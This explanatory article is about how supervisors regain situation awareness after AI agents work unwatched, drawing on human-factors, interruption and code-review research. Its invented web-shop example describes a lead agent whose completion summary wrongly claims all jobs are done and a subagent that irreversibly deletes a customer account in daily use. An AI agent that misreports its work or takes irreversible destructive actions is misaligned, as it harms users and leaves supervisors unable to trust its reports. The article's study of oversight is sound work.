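# How supervisors regain situation awareness after AI agents have worked in the background

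## What does a supervisor need to know when a background agent finishes?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. It might search files, edit some of them, run a command, and use the output to choose its next step. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, and they exclude tools that only complete the line a programmer is typing. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and give each of them part of the task. The agent that divides the task is called the lead agent.

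The supervisor is the person who gives the agent a task and must judge the result. A background run is a stretch of agent work that the supervisor does not watch, often because they are doing something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. In a background run the supervisor does not watch, so they have to discover during the review whatever they did not settle beforehand. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

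### What the agent hands over

Coding agents are the best documented case. The descriptions below come from two companies writing about their own products, so they are evidence of what a supervisor receives but not of how well it works.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, "works in the background, then requests your review" (GitHub, 2026). The supervisor can start a session and close the laptop while the agent carries on in the cloud. GitHub says the supervisor can also check progress from a phone and redirect the agent along the way. The result is a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project's shared code. Its main part is a diff, which shows the lines added, removed or changed in each file. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells supervisors to check the pull request thoroughly before merging. Where a project requires approvals, the supervisor's own approval does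 not count, so another reviewer has to approve as well.

The log behind a pull request records each step the agent took and what came back (researchers also call it a trace or trajectory). Each commit, or saved batch of changes, lists Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and since March 2026 it has included a link to the log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A few months later, GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) announced tools that let a supervisor ask a chat assistant what a finished session changed, what it validated and why, though the answer is another machine-written account and not the log itself.

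Cursor, a rival coding tool, adds screenshots and videos. In Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, each agent opens the program it has written in a browser, clicks through it, and attaches screenshots, videos and log references to the pull request. Cursor presents these as a quick way to validate the changes without copying them to one's own computer. Each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its work apart from that of other agents, so a supervisor can run many at once.

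Most agents also write a completion summary of their own work when they finish, and many include the output of automated tests. These are all review formats, the forms in which finished work reaches the supervisor, and each leaves something out.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer maintains a small web shop. At 2 p.m. they ask an agent to fix the pagination of the order list, add a data export so the accountant can download all orders, and clear old test data out of the customer database. Then they leave for two hours. A lead agent splits the jobs among three subagents.

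The pagination subagent changes the function that fetches orders so that it returns fifty at a time. The export subagent, working in the same file, writes a download that calls this function, so the accountant will get only fifty orders and no warning that there are more. The clean-up subagent deletes every customer record with "test" in its name, including an account that support staff use every day to send replacement parcels. The automated tests all pass, but they run on a sample shop with only a dozen orders.

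At four o'clock the developer comes back to a pull request, a long log and a summary in which the lead agent reports that all three jobs are done and all tests pass. The tests do pass, but not all three jobs are done.

### Three levels of awareness

The developer now lacks what researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and systems, call situation awareness. This means noticing what is the case, understanding what it means and anticipating what follows. The standard theory comes from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), in which attention and working memory are the critical limits on how much of a situation a person can take in. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews from fields such as healthcare, driving and cybersecurity and found that all of them referred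 to Endsley's three levels of perception, comprehension and projection.

Endsley was thinking of people who operate something that keeps changing, such as an aircraft. Finished agent work mostly doesn't change, but the levels still apply. Perception means the developer notices that two subagents edited the same file and that customer records are gone. Comprehension means seeing that the limit of fifty now applies to the export too, and that one of the deleted accounts was in daily use. Projection means foreseeing that the accountant's totals will be too low and that the support desk cannot send its next parcel.

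To project what will happen next, a returning supervisor needs to know which of the agent's changes have already taken effect and which are still proposals. The export fault does no harm until somebody merges the pull request, but the deletion has already happened, and rejecting the pull request will not restore the records.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, apply Endsley's scheme to long agent tasks and conclude that a supervisor needs to know whether the work matches the requirements and what consequential decisions the agent made. Consequential decisions are choices the agent made alone that affect whether the result meets the supervisor's aims. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a data set changes which population the analysis describes. One that deletes saved data while cleaning up after a session may remove something the user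 needed. Sun and colleagues point out that such a choice can be reasonable and still call for the user's judgment. That seems right, and it means supervisors have to do more than find bugs. The developer would have wanted to know that the agent deleted everything with "test" in its name, even though that was a sensible reading of the order.

Moens and colleagues quote critics of the theory. One called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", and others think three levels are too crude for something people do continuously. In a rival model, expectations guide what people look for, and what they find changes their expectations. This model may fit the returning developer better, because someone who reads "all tests pass" first begins the review expecting sound work and will probably look in fewer places. The three levels are still a useful list of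 what the developer must end up knowing, even if they don't describe the psychology well.

### Out of the loop

People who hand a task to automation but stay responsible for it tend to lose track of what the automation is doing and of the state of the system it controls. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, divide it into trouble detecting that something has failed and trouble working out what state the system is in. One of their examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation did what they had asked, but they didn't realize which mode it was in.

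People seem to lose situation awareness under automation for several reasons. They watch less carefully once a machine appears reliable. They receive information passively instead of gathering it by acting, which is probably the most harmful change. The feedback they get also changes, and their skills may fade over the years. When the automation then fails, they take longer to decide what to do.

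One remedy is to leave part of the task with the person. This literature treats automation as a matter of degree. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared different ways of dividing control between human and computer in a dynamic control task, aiming to keep the operator involved.

A pilot using autopilot is still in the cockpit, but the web-shop developer did not watch the agent work at all. The developer can usually take an hour over a review, though, while a pilot may have only seconds to respond. Some of that hour goes on working out where the task stands. Interruption experiments measure this time, mainly as resumption lag, the time between returning to a task and the first useful action on it.

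### Who changed what, where, when, how and why

Long before AI agents existed, people were returning to work that others had changed. In *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, Tam and Greenberg (2006) asked what people who take turns on a shared document or drawing need to know to keep up with one another.

Their opening case comes from the Canadian town of Canmore, where a property company and the town's planning office sent a subdivision plan back and forth, making changes each round. In one round the company added a gate across the main entrance. The office missed it and approved the plan, and no one in authority noticed that the town now had a gated community until the subdivision was built. The gate was a small mark in a complicated drawing with many other alterations, and the office had nothing to help it spot the changes. The company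 maintained that it had told a member of staff, and that approval gave it the right to build. Psychologists use the term change blindness for failing to notice a change that happened while one was not looking.

According to Tam and Greenberg, a returning person first asks whether anything has changed since they last looked, and a system should let them find out with very little effort. Six more specific questions follow, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented web shop.

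| Question | For the web-shop developer |
|---|---|
| Where? | Which files changed, and did anything change outside the files, such as the database? |
| Who? | Which subagent made each change, and did two of them work in the same place? |
| What? | Which functions are new or different, and which customer records are gone? |
| How? | What rule did the clean-up subagent use to pick records for deletion? |
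| When? | Did the export subagent write its download before or after the limit of fifty came in? |
| Why? | What made the clean-up subagent treat "test" in a name as proof that nobody needed the account? |

People may approach these questions through an object (what happened to this file?), a collaborator (what did the export subagent do?) or an area of the work (what went on in the database?). The order varies, and one answer often prompts another question.

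For the "how" question, Tam and Greenberg distinguish outcome history, the difference between the old state and the new one, from process history, the steps between them. A newspaper editor reading a reporter's article wants only the outcome, while a graphic artist curious about a visual effect wants the process. In agent work, the diff is an outcome history and the log is a process history. A supervisor who trusts the agent as an editor trusts a good reporter will rarely open the log. Similarly, Tam and Greenberg cite earlier work in which collaborators could be less interested in changes made by co-authors they had known for a long time. With an agent, paying less attention can lead to overreliance, which means accepting incorrect results.

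The "who" question used to be easy to answer. Copilot's commits list the product and the person who ordered the work. This roughly establishes responsibility, but the developer can't determine from it alone which of three subagents capped the export at fifty. Attribution means establishing which agent took an action or caused a result.

The question of why a change was made has changed most since 2006. Tam and Greenberg thought it was extremely difficult for computers to capture the motives behind a change, and expected people to write notes explaining them. Agents now write plenty of fluent explanations, and the difficulty is knowing whether these match what the agents did.

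### How researchers measure awareness

To find out whether a review format helps, researchers need a way to measure what the supervisor has understood. Moens and colleagues counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most with little evidence behind them.

The best supported measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. An experimenter stops a task at moments the participant cannot predict, hides the displays and asks questions covering all three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time, rising to 94% in the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. Moens and colleagues caution that the case for its validity rests heavily on two meta-analyses, which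 may not be independent of each other, and that the test is only as good as its questions, which someone has to write anew for every task.

The method of freezing a task and asking questions can also be used on finished agent work. An experimenter could stop the web-shop developer ten minutes into the review, hide the pull request and ask which file two subagents edited, which deleted account was still in use, and what the accountant will receive next month. A related method leaves the information on the screen and measures how long the person takes to answer. It detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and its scores vary with workload, but it may still suit reviewers because looking things up is part of their job.

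Self-ratings, in which participants score their own awareness on a scale after the task, are much easier to collect. But most studies that compared the most common scale with probe questions found no significant correlation between the two. Self-ratings appear to track confidence and workload instead. In one study, the scale correlated positively with how confident people were in their answers and negatively with how many they got right. Outcomes affect the ratings too, since people who succeed at a task may remember having understood it. Passing tests or a polished summary could therefore raise a developer's rating even if the developer knew nothing about the deleted account.

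The remaining option is to measure performance by planting errors in the finished work, counting how many the reviewer finds, and timing how long they take to resume work. This comes closest to measuring what a supervisor is there to do. It reveals less about awareness, and Moens and colleagues reject the assumption that one directly causes the other. A developer might correctly reject the web-shop pull request because they dislike the layout of the download page, without having noticed either fault. Another might approve it within four minutes of sitting down, which would count as a fast recovery even though the accountant would still get fifty orders.

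## What does interruption research show about returning after an absence?

A supervisor who returns to finished work has to recover their own intentions and find out what happened in the meantime. Interruption researchers have studied the first mostly with puzzles and planning games that don't change while the person is away, and the second with simulations of air defense, drone missions and ship control that keep running. Nearly all of these absences lasted between a few seconds and two minutes, so the measured recovery times are a poor guide to a two-hour background run, though the explanations for them may generalize better.

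### Losing and recovering one's own goals

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that a goal is an ordinary memory of something one intends to do, which fades and competes with other goals. Models of problem solving had often treated goals as a stack, where each new goal goes on top and achieving it makes the one underneath available again, intact. The paper argues that the stack began as a convenience for model builders and that psychologists came to mistake it for a fact about the mind.

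Whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. Activation depends on how much use the goal has had and how old it is:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. Suppose the web-shop developer from the invented example, just before leaving, thinks for two seconds about checking that the accountant gets every order. Altmann and Trafton assume that people can call a goal to mind about ten times a second, so n reaches 20 and activation is about 2.65. The developer then turns to an email. After half a minute, n is still 20, but T is 32 seconds and activation has dropped to about 1.26. A new goal that has had one second of attention has an activation of 2.30, so the goal of dealing with the email is now more active than the goal of checking the orders.

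Rehearsing every goal thoroughly does not solve the problem, because a goal that got a lot of attention in the morning interferes more with recalling other goals in the afternoon. Activation also fluctuates at random, so people sometimes recall the wrong goal when the right one is only slightly more active.

Once newer goals have become more active than an old one, the person needs a cue to bring the old one back. A cue is anything in the surroundings or in the person's thoughts that they associate with the goal, and attending to it gives the goal extra activation. The association forms only if the person has the cue and the goal in mind at the same time before setting the goal aside, so a useful cue must be present both when they leave and when they return. It should also be associated with few other goals, because a cue linked to many goals does little to bring back any one of them. Altmann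 and Trafton tested this account by simulating how long people take and what mistakes they make on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must repeatedly put one move on hold to make another.

If the model is right, a pull request is a weak cue for what the supervisor intended. When the supervisor left, the text in front of them was their own instructions to the agent. On return they see a title, a summary and a list of files, none of which existed when they formed their goals. Putting the original instructions at the top of the review should help them remember more of what they had in mind. This is an inference from the model, and the experiments behind it did not involve agents.

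### Preparing to leave

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, tested whether a few seconds of preparation help people resume a task. They measured resumption lag as the time until the participant's first click or key press. They caution that the activation formula fits behavior over a few tens of seconds and that a fuller version may fit longer periods better, so the developer's figures above should not be extended to two hours.

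The 17 participants, all employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, planned tank attacks in a simulation, dividing up fuel and ammunition. The program interrupted them ten times in each 20-minute session, switching them for about 30 seconds to classifying approaching aircraft and missile sites. Eight participants got an eight-second warning, during which the mouse and keyboard froze, and the other nine got no warning. All participants thought aloud, which let the researchers count how often they prepared to resume the task. The software also reset the cursor and windows after every interruption, so participants couldn't use them to find their place.

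Participants who were warned before an interruption prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the others. Of the remarks that showed preparation, 62% were about what to do next and 38% were about the current state of the task. One participant planned to "adjust the munitions to get below the payload level when I come back." About four in five remarks referred to something visible on the screen, which fits the idea that people link goals to things they expect to see again.

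In the first session the warned participants resumed faster, but practice helped the others catch up, and by the second session the difference was no longer reliable. The warning took eight seconds and saved about four. Trafton and colleagues think a warning of one or two seconds might work as well.

Supervisors who hand work to an agent have a better chance to prepare than any of these participants, because supervisors choose when to leave. In the tank game, participants could still take their planned next step when they came back. After a background run, the agent may have already done that step or taken another route. The supervisor's standard for judging the result still applies, so a note such as "the export must match last month's total" is probably more useful than a note about what to do next.

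In *The effect of interruption duration and demand on resuming suspended goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found that people resumed a task more slowly after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones. The interruptions in their experiments lasted up to a minute. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found both effects in the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. Supervisors who do other difficult work during a background run, perhaps on other agents, are at a disadvantage because their interruption is both long and demanding.

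Studies of programmers come closer to the length of real absences. *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2011) analyzed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. Coding resumed within a minute in only about a tenth of sessions, and in only 7% did the programmer start editing without first visiting other places in the code. *Evaluating cues for resuming interrupted programming tasks* (Parnin and DeLine, 2010) surveyed developers about how they cope with interruptions and found that they rely heavily on notes to themselves. So programmers usually spend minutes revisiting their own work before they can add to it. After a background run, the most recent work is the agent's, so it lacks the traces that would normally remind programmers of their own thinking.

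### Rebuilding the picture

The memory-for-goals account suits tasks with a definite next step. The psychologist Dario Salvucci has argued that in applied work, where an interruption may last minutes and the task involves more than one memory, people reconstruct their place more than they retrieve it. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) reached the same view from a naval simulation in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*. After a 24-second interruption, their participants made shorter eye fixations for about 40 seconds, a pattern that researchers associate with taking in a scene quickly. Other experiments with supervisory tasks have found that people returning to a task scan more objects than usual and tend to look again at those they looked at before leaving. They seem to rebuild the scene while also using familiar objects as cues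 to retrieve their place.

*The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions* (Loft, Sadler and colleagues, 2015) showed that an interruption can reduce situation awareness even when the scene has barely changed. Participants watched a simulated submarine display, looking for other vessels that changed heading and deciding whether to engage enemies. During the interruption, the screen went blank for 20 seconds while they did a classification task, and they returned to essentially the same scene. They were then slower to make correct engagement decisions, and slower and less accurate at detecting heading changes, even though all these decisions came at least 40 seconds after their return. Loft and colleagues suggest that participants had to work out again where the vessels were in relation to one another, either because they had forgotten or because they had never taken it in properly.

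This means that even with a perfect list of the agent's changes, the supervisor would still have to remember some things that did not change. In the web shop, support staff use an account with "test" in its name. No list of changes would include that fact, yet the developer has to remember it to see that deleting the account was a mistake.

### Why people miss changes

People usually notice a change in plain view because it causes a flicker or a movement. In the standard laboratory demonstration of change blindness, a viewer sees two versions of a picture separated by a short blank screen. The blank hides the flicker, so even a prominent difference takes time and effort to find. Someone returning from an interruption has also missed the flicker or movement, and has to compare what they see with what they remember.

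St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, explain why people do this comparison poorly. People store only the details they need at the time, so they often have little to compare with. When objects move, people also have to match each one to an object they saw before, which may be nearly impossible if many objects look alike. St. John and Smallman divide recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, recalling one's goals on return, detecting changes, and working out what they mean and how to respond. They thought designers had neglected the detection stage because people assume that an important change will be obvious.

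In a simulated airspace, participants with only a map missed 48% of the significant changes that occurred while they were away and 30% of those that occurred while they were watching. Watching an agent work would therefore not guarantee noticing what it did.

People also overestimate their ability to spot changes. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes an experiment in which undergraduates looked for threatening changes among aircraft near a warship, both while monitoring and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With displays comparable to those of navy operators, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task.

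Software does not have this weakness when it has both the old and new versions of something, as it does when it produces a diff. Showing people the differences so that they notice the important ones is harder.

### Why a list beat a replay

The same experiment tested three ways of showing changes. One group had a list of changes in time order beside the map. A second had the list plus a red circle around each aircraft that had changed. A third had CHEX (Change History Explicit), a table of changes that participants could sort by time, aircraft or type of change. Clicking a row highlighted the aircraft on the map and all its other changes.

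The plain list was better than no help. Adding the circles brought no further improvement, since they all looked alike and cluttered the map. CHEX did best, and with 40 aircraft on the screen it improved the speed of identifying changes by 80% over the bare map and by 40% over the circles. Its linked table located each aircraft on the map and brought together that aircraft's separate changes, which users of the plain list had to do themselves.

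In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes then compared CHEX with instant replay, which many users and professionals in the field had expected to work well. Thirty-five people each used one of five displays to monitor about 50 aircraft through three 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained about 36 significant changes, such as an aircraft crossing a range ring, descending suddenly or turning toward the ship. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 or 120 seconds, while the aircraft kept flying.

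| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare map | Nothing | Participants reported about 60% of changes |
| Plain replay | The missed period again, at 20 times normal speed | About 60%, and slower than the bare map |
| Replay with markers | The same, with a red triangle on each aircraft at the moment it changed | Nearly 80% |
| Markers without replay | Red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but more wrong reports than any other display |
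| CHEX | A table of changes linked to the map | 100%, with the fastest reports and the fewest wrong ones |

CHEX users took about 10 seconds per report for changes that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for users of the bare map and 32 seconds for users of plain replay.

Replay failed because viewers still had to notice the changes themselves, and people miss many changes even when they watch events live. Each change in a replay also disappears after a moment, whereas a row in a table stays until the reader has dealt with it.

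Noticing which aircraft has changed is a different skill from identifying how it changed. A triangle marked each changed aircraft but didn't show how it had changed, so participants guessed, often wrongly. The CHEX table showed both which aircraft had changed and how.

Replaying a two-minute gap at 20 times normal speed takes only six seconds. Participants ran the plain replay more than 30 times in each scenario, although each scenario had only five interruptions, and they did not use it any less as the experiment went on. St. John and colleagues conclude that people keep faith in a display because it looks realistic, even when it does not help them. Frequent use of a review format, or users' liking for it, is therefore not a sign that it works.

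The experiments may overstate CHEX's advantage. Its designers ran them, with only about seven participants per display. More importantly, the software logged exactly the changes that participants had to report, so the task was close to copying a list, and a perfect score mostly shows that participants could read the list. The experiment does show that reading a good list is far easier than searching for changes, and that people still have to search when they watch a replay.

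Playing back a recorded agent session is the nearest equivalent to instant replay. Cursor's videos differ because they show the finished program rather than the work that produced it.

### Timelines for drone supervisors

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought that replay had not been tested fairly, because the earlier tool neither highlighted events nor let users choose which ones to see. They built a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat area or a change in a drone's route. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. In the other, users could also play any stretch of time as an animation.

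Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes and left six times, for about two minutes each, to do a search task in the next room. Participants who had clickable event icons, with or without an animated replay, detected 90% of the events that happened while they were away, and those with neither detected 75%. Recovery times did not differ reliably. When the situation was complicated, participants with only the icons tended to recover faster than those who also had the animation, presumably because they could jump from event to event and skip the quiet stretches. The study was meant to improve replay, but the icons were the most useful part, and they worked much like a list.

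Detecting more events did not always lead to better decisions. Scott and colleagues distinguished simple decisions, with one workable action, from complex ones, where several actions would work but past events made one the best. In one complex case, a threat area had moved south during the interruption, so the drone should have passed it on the north side. The map on return showed the threat's current position, but operators needed the history to see which way it was moving. The timelines did not improve complex decisions. They seemed to help with simple ones, although the result just missed even the lenient threshold the researchers had set. Participants also found the timeline cluttered, relying on the icons for threats and targets and finding little use for those about the drones' own status.

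The next version of the timeline had only four rows, for attacks on a convoy, destroyed drones, strikes scheduled too late, and communication failures. The user was now a mission commander who had to get the convoy safely through hostile territory. In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) tested 12 people, half of them with the timeline, and interrupted them for a minute at a time. Only two people clicked on the timeline. Participants with military training took about 25 seconds longer to recover with it than without it. Most of the 12 said they had relied on their memory of the map, and some had also noted the time of the interruption so they could look for newer messages afterward.

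*Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) tested the timeline again with 24 people, who each worked with and without it. This time it helped a great deal, cutting average recovery time from 28 seconds to 9.8 and improving decisions in both simple and complex situations. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) also reports faster and more accurate recovery with an interactive timeline.

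The second trial required participants to pass a competence test first and used harder scenarios. The interruptions lasted two minutes instead of one, and the task that filled them was more absorbing so that people could not rely on memory. Any of these changes may explain the reversal. One plausible explanation is that people ignore a record of changes while they think they remember the situation, and consult it when they know they don't. Most supervisors returning after a background run will know that they don't remember the situation.

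### When the aid gets in the way

van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, studied a computer system that holds a ship in place with its own propellers. An operator watches over it and takes over when something fails. Twenty-two students monitored nine numbers, such as wind strength and thruster power, until an alarm sounded, and then chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. In some scenarios an arrow appeared beside any number that had risen or fallen significantly. In some, participants spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task.

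| Condition | Correct responses | Time to respond correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds |
| Away for two minutes, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds |
| Away for two minutes, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds |

The arrows brought accuracy back to the level of people who had never left, but most of the delay remained. Van der Kleij and colleagues use St. John and Smallman's stages to explain that the arrows helped people detect changes but did not remind them what they had been doing. The arrows did not help participants who watched throughout. Those participants were 70% accurate with the arrows and 80% accurate without them, a difference that could be chance.

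Hodgetts and colleagues got a worse result with a table of changes modeled on CHEX. Their 62 students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would strike, and shoot them down, all simultaneously. One group had the table beside the radar, another had a display of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and a third had neither. After an interruption, the group without aids took its first action in 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the group with the table and 3.0 for the group with the time display. The group with the table also reported a higher mental load and defended the ship somewhat less well, though the difference in defense was not statistically reliable. In the 40 seconds after returning, they spent only about 5% of their viewing time on the table.

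This result is weaker evidence against change lists than it seems. To isolate the effect of the interruption itself, the experimenters made sure that no aircraft became hostile while participants were away or in the 20 seconds before and after. The table therefore had almost nothing important to show at that point, though it could still take up attention. It also listed every change, trivial or not. The experiment is good evidence that an unfiltered list burdens busy people, but it does not test whether a list helps someone who has missed something important.

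Researchers disagree about when to show the information. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest hiding such aids at the moment of return, when the load is highest, and bringing them back gradually. St. John and Smallman suggest making new changes visible immediately on return, even if this adds some clutter, because taking them in is then the main job. St. John and Smallman's advice seems better suited to a supervisor with one finished pull request, since nothing else on the screen needs action. A supervisor who comes back to five agents, two of them waiting for an answer, is in a situation more like that of the students with missiles in the air.

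### From radar screens to background runs

The results about speed matter least for supervising agents, because a few seconds' delay, which can be fatal in air defense, is trivial to a developer with an hour for the review. The results about missed changes matter more, because a supervisor who overlooks a deletion will usually not get another chance to catch it before it causes trouble.

How well CHEX's approach would work for AI agents depends on whether people can specify in advance which changes are significant. For aircraft, St. John and Smallman proposed simple "trip wires" based on the operators' task, such as an alert when an aircraft drops below a certain altitude. Similar rules would suit some agent actions. A rule that reports every deleted customer record would have alerted the web-shop developer to the lost support account. But people would probably not have thought to write a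 rule for the other fault, where a limit meant for a web page also cut short an accountant's download.

The web shop fault also differs from the aircraft changes on the radar screen, which each had meaning alone and could be reported one at a time. The entries "the order function now returns fifty orders" and "the new export uses the order function" are each harmless. Readers can find the fault only by combining them, which takes comprehension and projection as well as perception. The CHEX experiments barely tested this, since participants only had to report changes. The drone studies did test it, with mixed results. Participants in the small 2006 study noticed more events but didn't make better complex decisions, while Sasangohar's participants did make better decisions.

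Supervisors can rely less on memory after a long background run. In the controlled experiments, longer interruptions were harder to recover from, but none lasted more than about two minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether a two-hour absence is much worse than a ten-minute one or only slightly worse. People may remember so little detail after ten minutes that a longer absence makes little further difference.

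Finally, the participants in these experiments had watched the airspace for several minutes before they left, so they were trying to recover a picture they once had. The web-shop developer may never have opened the file that the agents edited, and certainly never saw the states it passed through between two o'clock and four. For a supervisor of agents, then, some of what interruption researchers call recovery is learning how part of the system works for the first time. A list of changes is of limited use to someone who does not know what was there before.

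## What do people miss when they review a diff?

A diff lists every edited line, so nobody has to decide in advance which changes matter. Reviewers still miss a lot, because some of an agent's actions don't change any project files, and because a reviewer can read a changed line without working out what it will do.

### What never reaches the diff

In the invented web shop, the diff covers one file. Near the top, a line that fetches the first fifty orders replaces one that fetched all of them. The code for the accountant's download is further down and is entirely new.

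The diff doesn't show the deleted customers, because it compares only the project's files and the clean-up subagent removed them by sending a command to the database. It also wouldn't show an email to customers or a changed setting on the hosting service. If the subagent had saved its command as a script in the project, the diff would have shown the rule about "test", but not whether the script had run or which customers it had matched.

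Work that an agent leaves undone is hard to notice because a diff doesn't show where code is missing. The download, for example, lacks code that keeps requesting the next fifty orders until none remain. Files that should have changed but didn't are also absent from the diff. Suppose the shop also sends its owner a monthly sales total, which code in another file calculates by calling the same function. No subagent touched that file, so it isn't in the diff, but the total will now cover only fifty orders.

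A diff also leaves out abandoned attempts. The export subagent might first have written a query that fetched every order directly, seen it time out on the shop's small server, and then used the existing function instead. The developer would see only the call to that function and never learn that the server has trouble handling a full export.

A diff also doesn't show the reasons for a change, unless the agent wrote them in code comments. The limit of fifty might come from the page design or from what the server can handle, and the developer needs to know which before lifting it for the download.

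The limit of fifty is different, because the diff shows it in full. It changes what the shop does, and the tests pass only because the sample shop has a dozen orders. Reviewers catch some faults of this sort. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who notices that an agent has wrongly altered one function call, rejects that edit, and checks the remaining five. That mistake was in a single edit, whereas to find the fault in the web shop, the developer has to connect a line near the top of the file with one much further down.

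### Faults in plain view

Programmers reviewed one another's code long before agents wrote any, and researchers have tested these reviews by planting defects in the code. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review one small change to an open-source program and two changes roughly ten times as large. Reviewers found 59% of the planted defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Because some defects are harder to find than others, the researchers also compared how often reviewers found one type, a function call with two inputs swapped, in changes of both sizes. In the small change 38 of 50 reviewers found it, while 9 of 25 found a defect of the same type in the first large change.

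Baum and colleagues can't tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or reviewers tried less hard. Reviewers spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large change and 21 on their second, which suggests that lower effort was at least part of the cause. Ordinary reviewers may do worse than these results show, because only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review finished all three, and those who dropped out had done worse on it.

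Some of the planted defects, such as the web shop's export fault, were delocalized, meaning that reviewers needed to combine knowledge of several parts of the code to find them, or could find them much more easily by doing so. Based on averages reported by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found about 27% of the delocalized defects in the large changes and 38% of the other defects in those changes. People with a larger working memory, the short-term store a person uses while thinking, found somewhat more delocalized defects but almost the same number of other defects. A good working memory seemed necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. The strongest predictor of success was the time a reviewer spent.

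Reviewers also give some parts of a diff more attention than others. Most review tools list files alphabetically. In slides about reviewers' behavior, Bacchelli (2022) reports that more than half of reviews began with the first file listed and that almost 40% of moves went to the next file in order. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position matters. Its 106 participants reviewed an invented five-file change to a shop's code. One file gave customers a discount by membership level but left out level 2, which should have received 10% off. Another calculated shipping, and a missing instruction made it charge British customers the default rate on top of their own. The researchers renamed the files so that some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, while others saw the reverse. They didn't tell anyone that the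 code contained faults.

| Planted fault | Reviewers who found it when its file came first | Reviewers who found it when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Double shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount fault was statistically significant. The share of participants who found it fell from 61% to 36%, which Fregnan and colleagues report as 64% lower odds. Thirty participants found neither fault. About three quarters thought the file's position hadn't affected them, so reviewers probably don't correct for it.

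It is less clear whether file order causes much harm in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) followed files through 330,343 pull requests and found that the next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, which the researchers call a very weak effect. The measure is also crude. A commit counted as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "error", and the analysis covered only files that somebody changed again, which helps explain why more than half of them look faulty. The figures for comments are more informative. With each extra file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a 20-file pull request has about a fifth of the odds of one in a two-file pull request. Reviewers may read some files carefully without commenting, but that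 seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The web shop's single pull request combines work on the order list with a new export, and could be split in two. In one experiment, splitting a change this way didn't help reviewers find more faults, though it did reduce false alarms. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) had 28 developers and students review changes to a simple arcade game. The changes ran to about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted faults. Half the participants received one pull request that mixed a new feature with a reorganization of existing code, and half received the same work as two pull requests. Reviewers of the mixed version made 20 correct finds out of a possible 42, and reviewers of the split version made 17. The groups didn't differ reliably in faults found, review time or understanding.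 The mixed version led to six false alarms and the split version to one.

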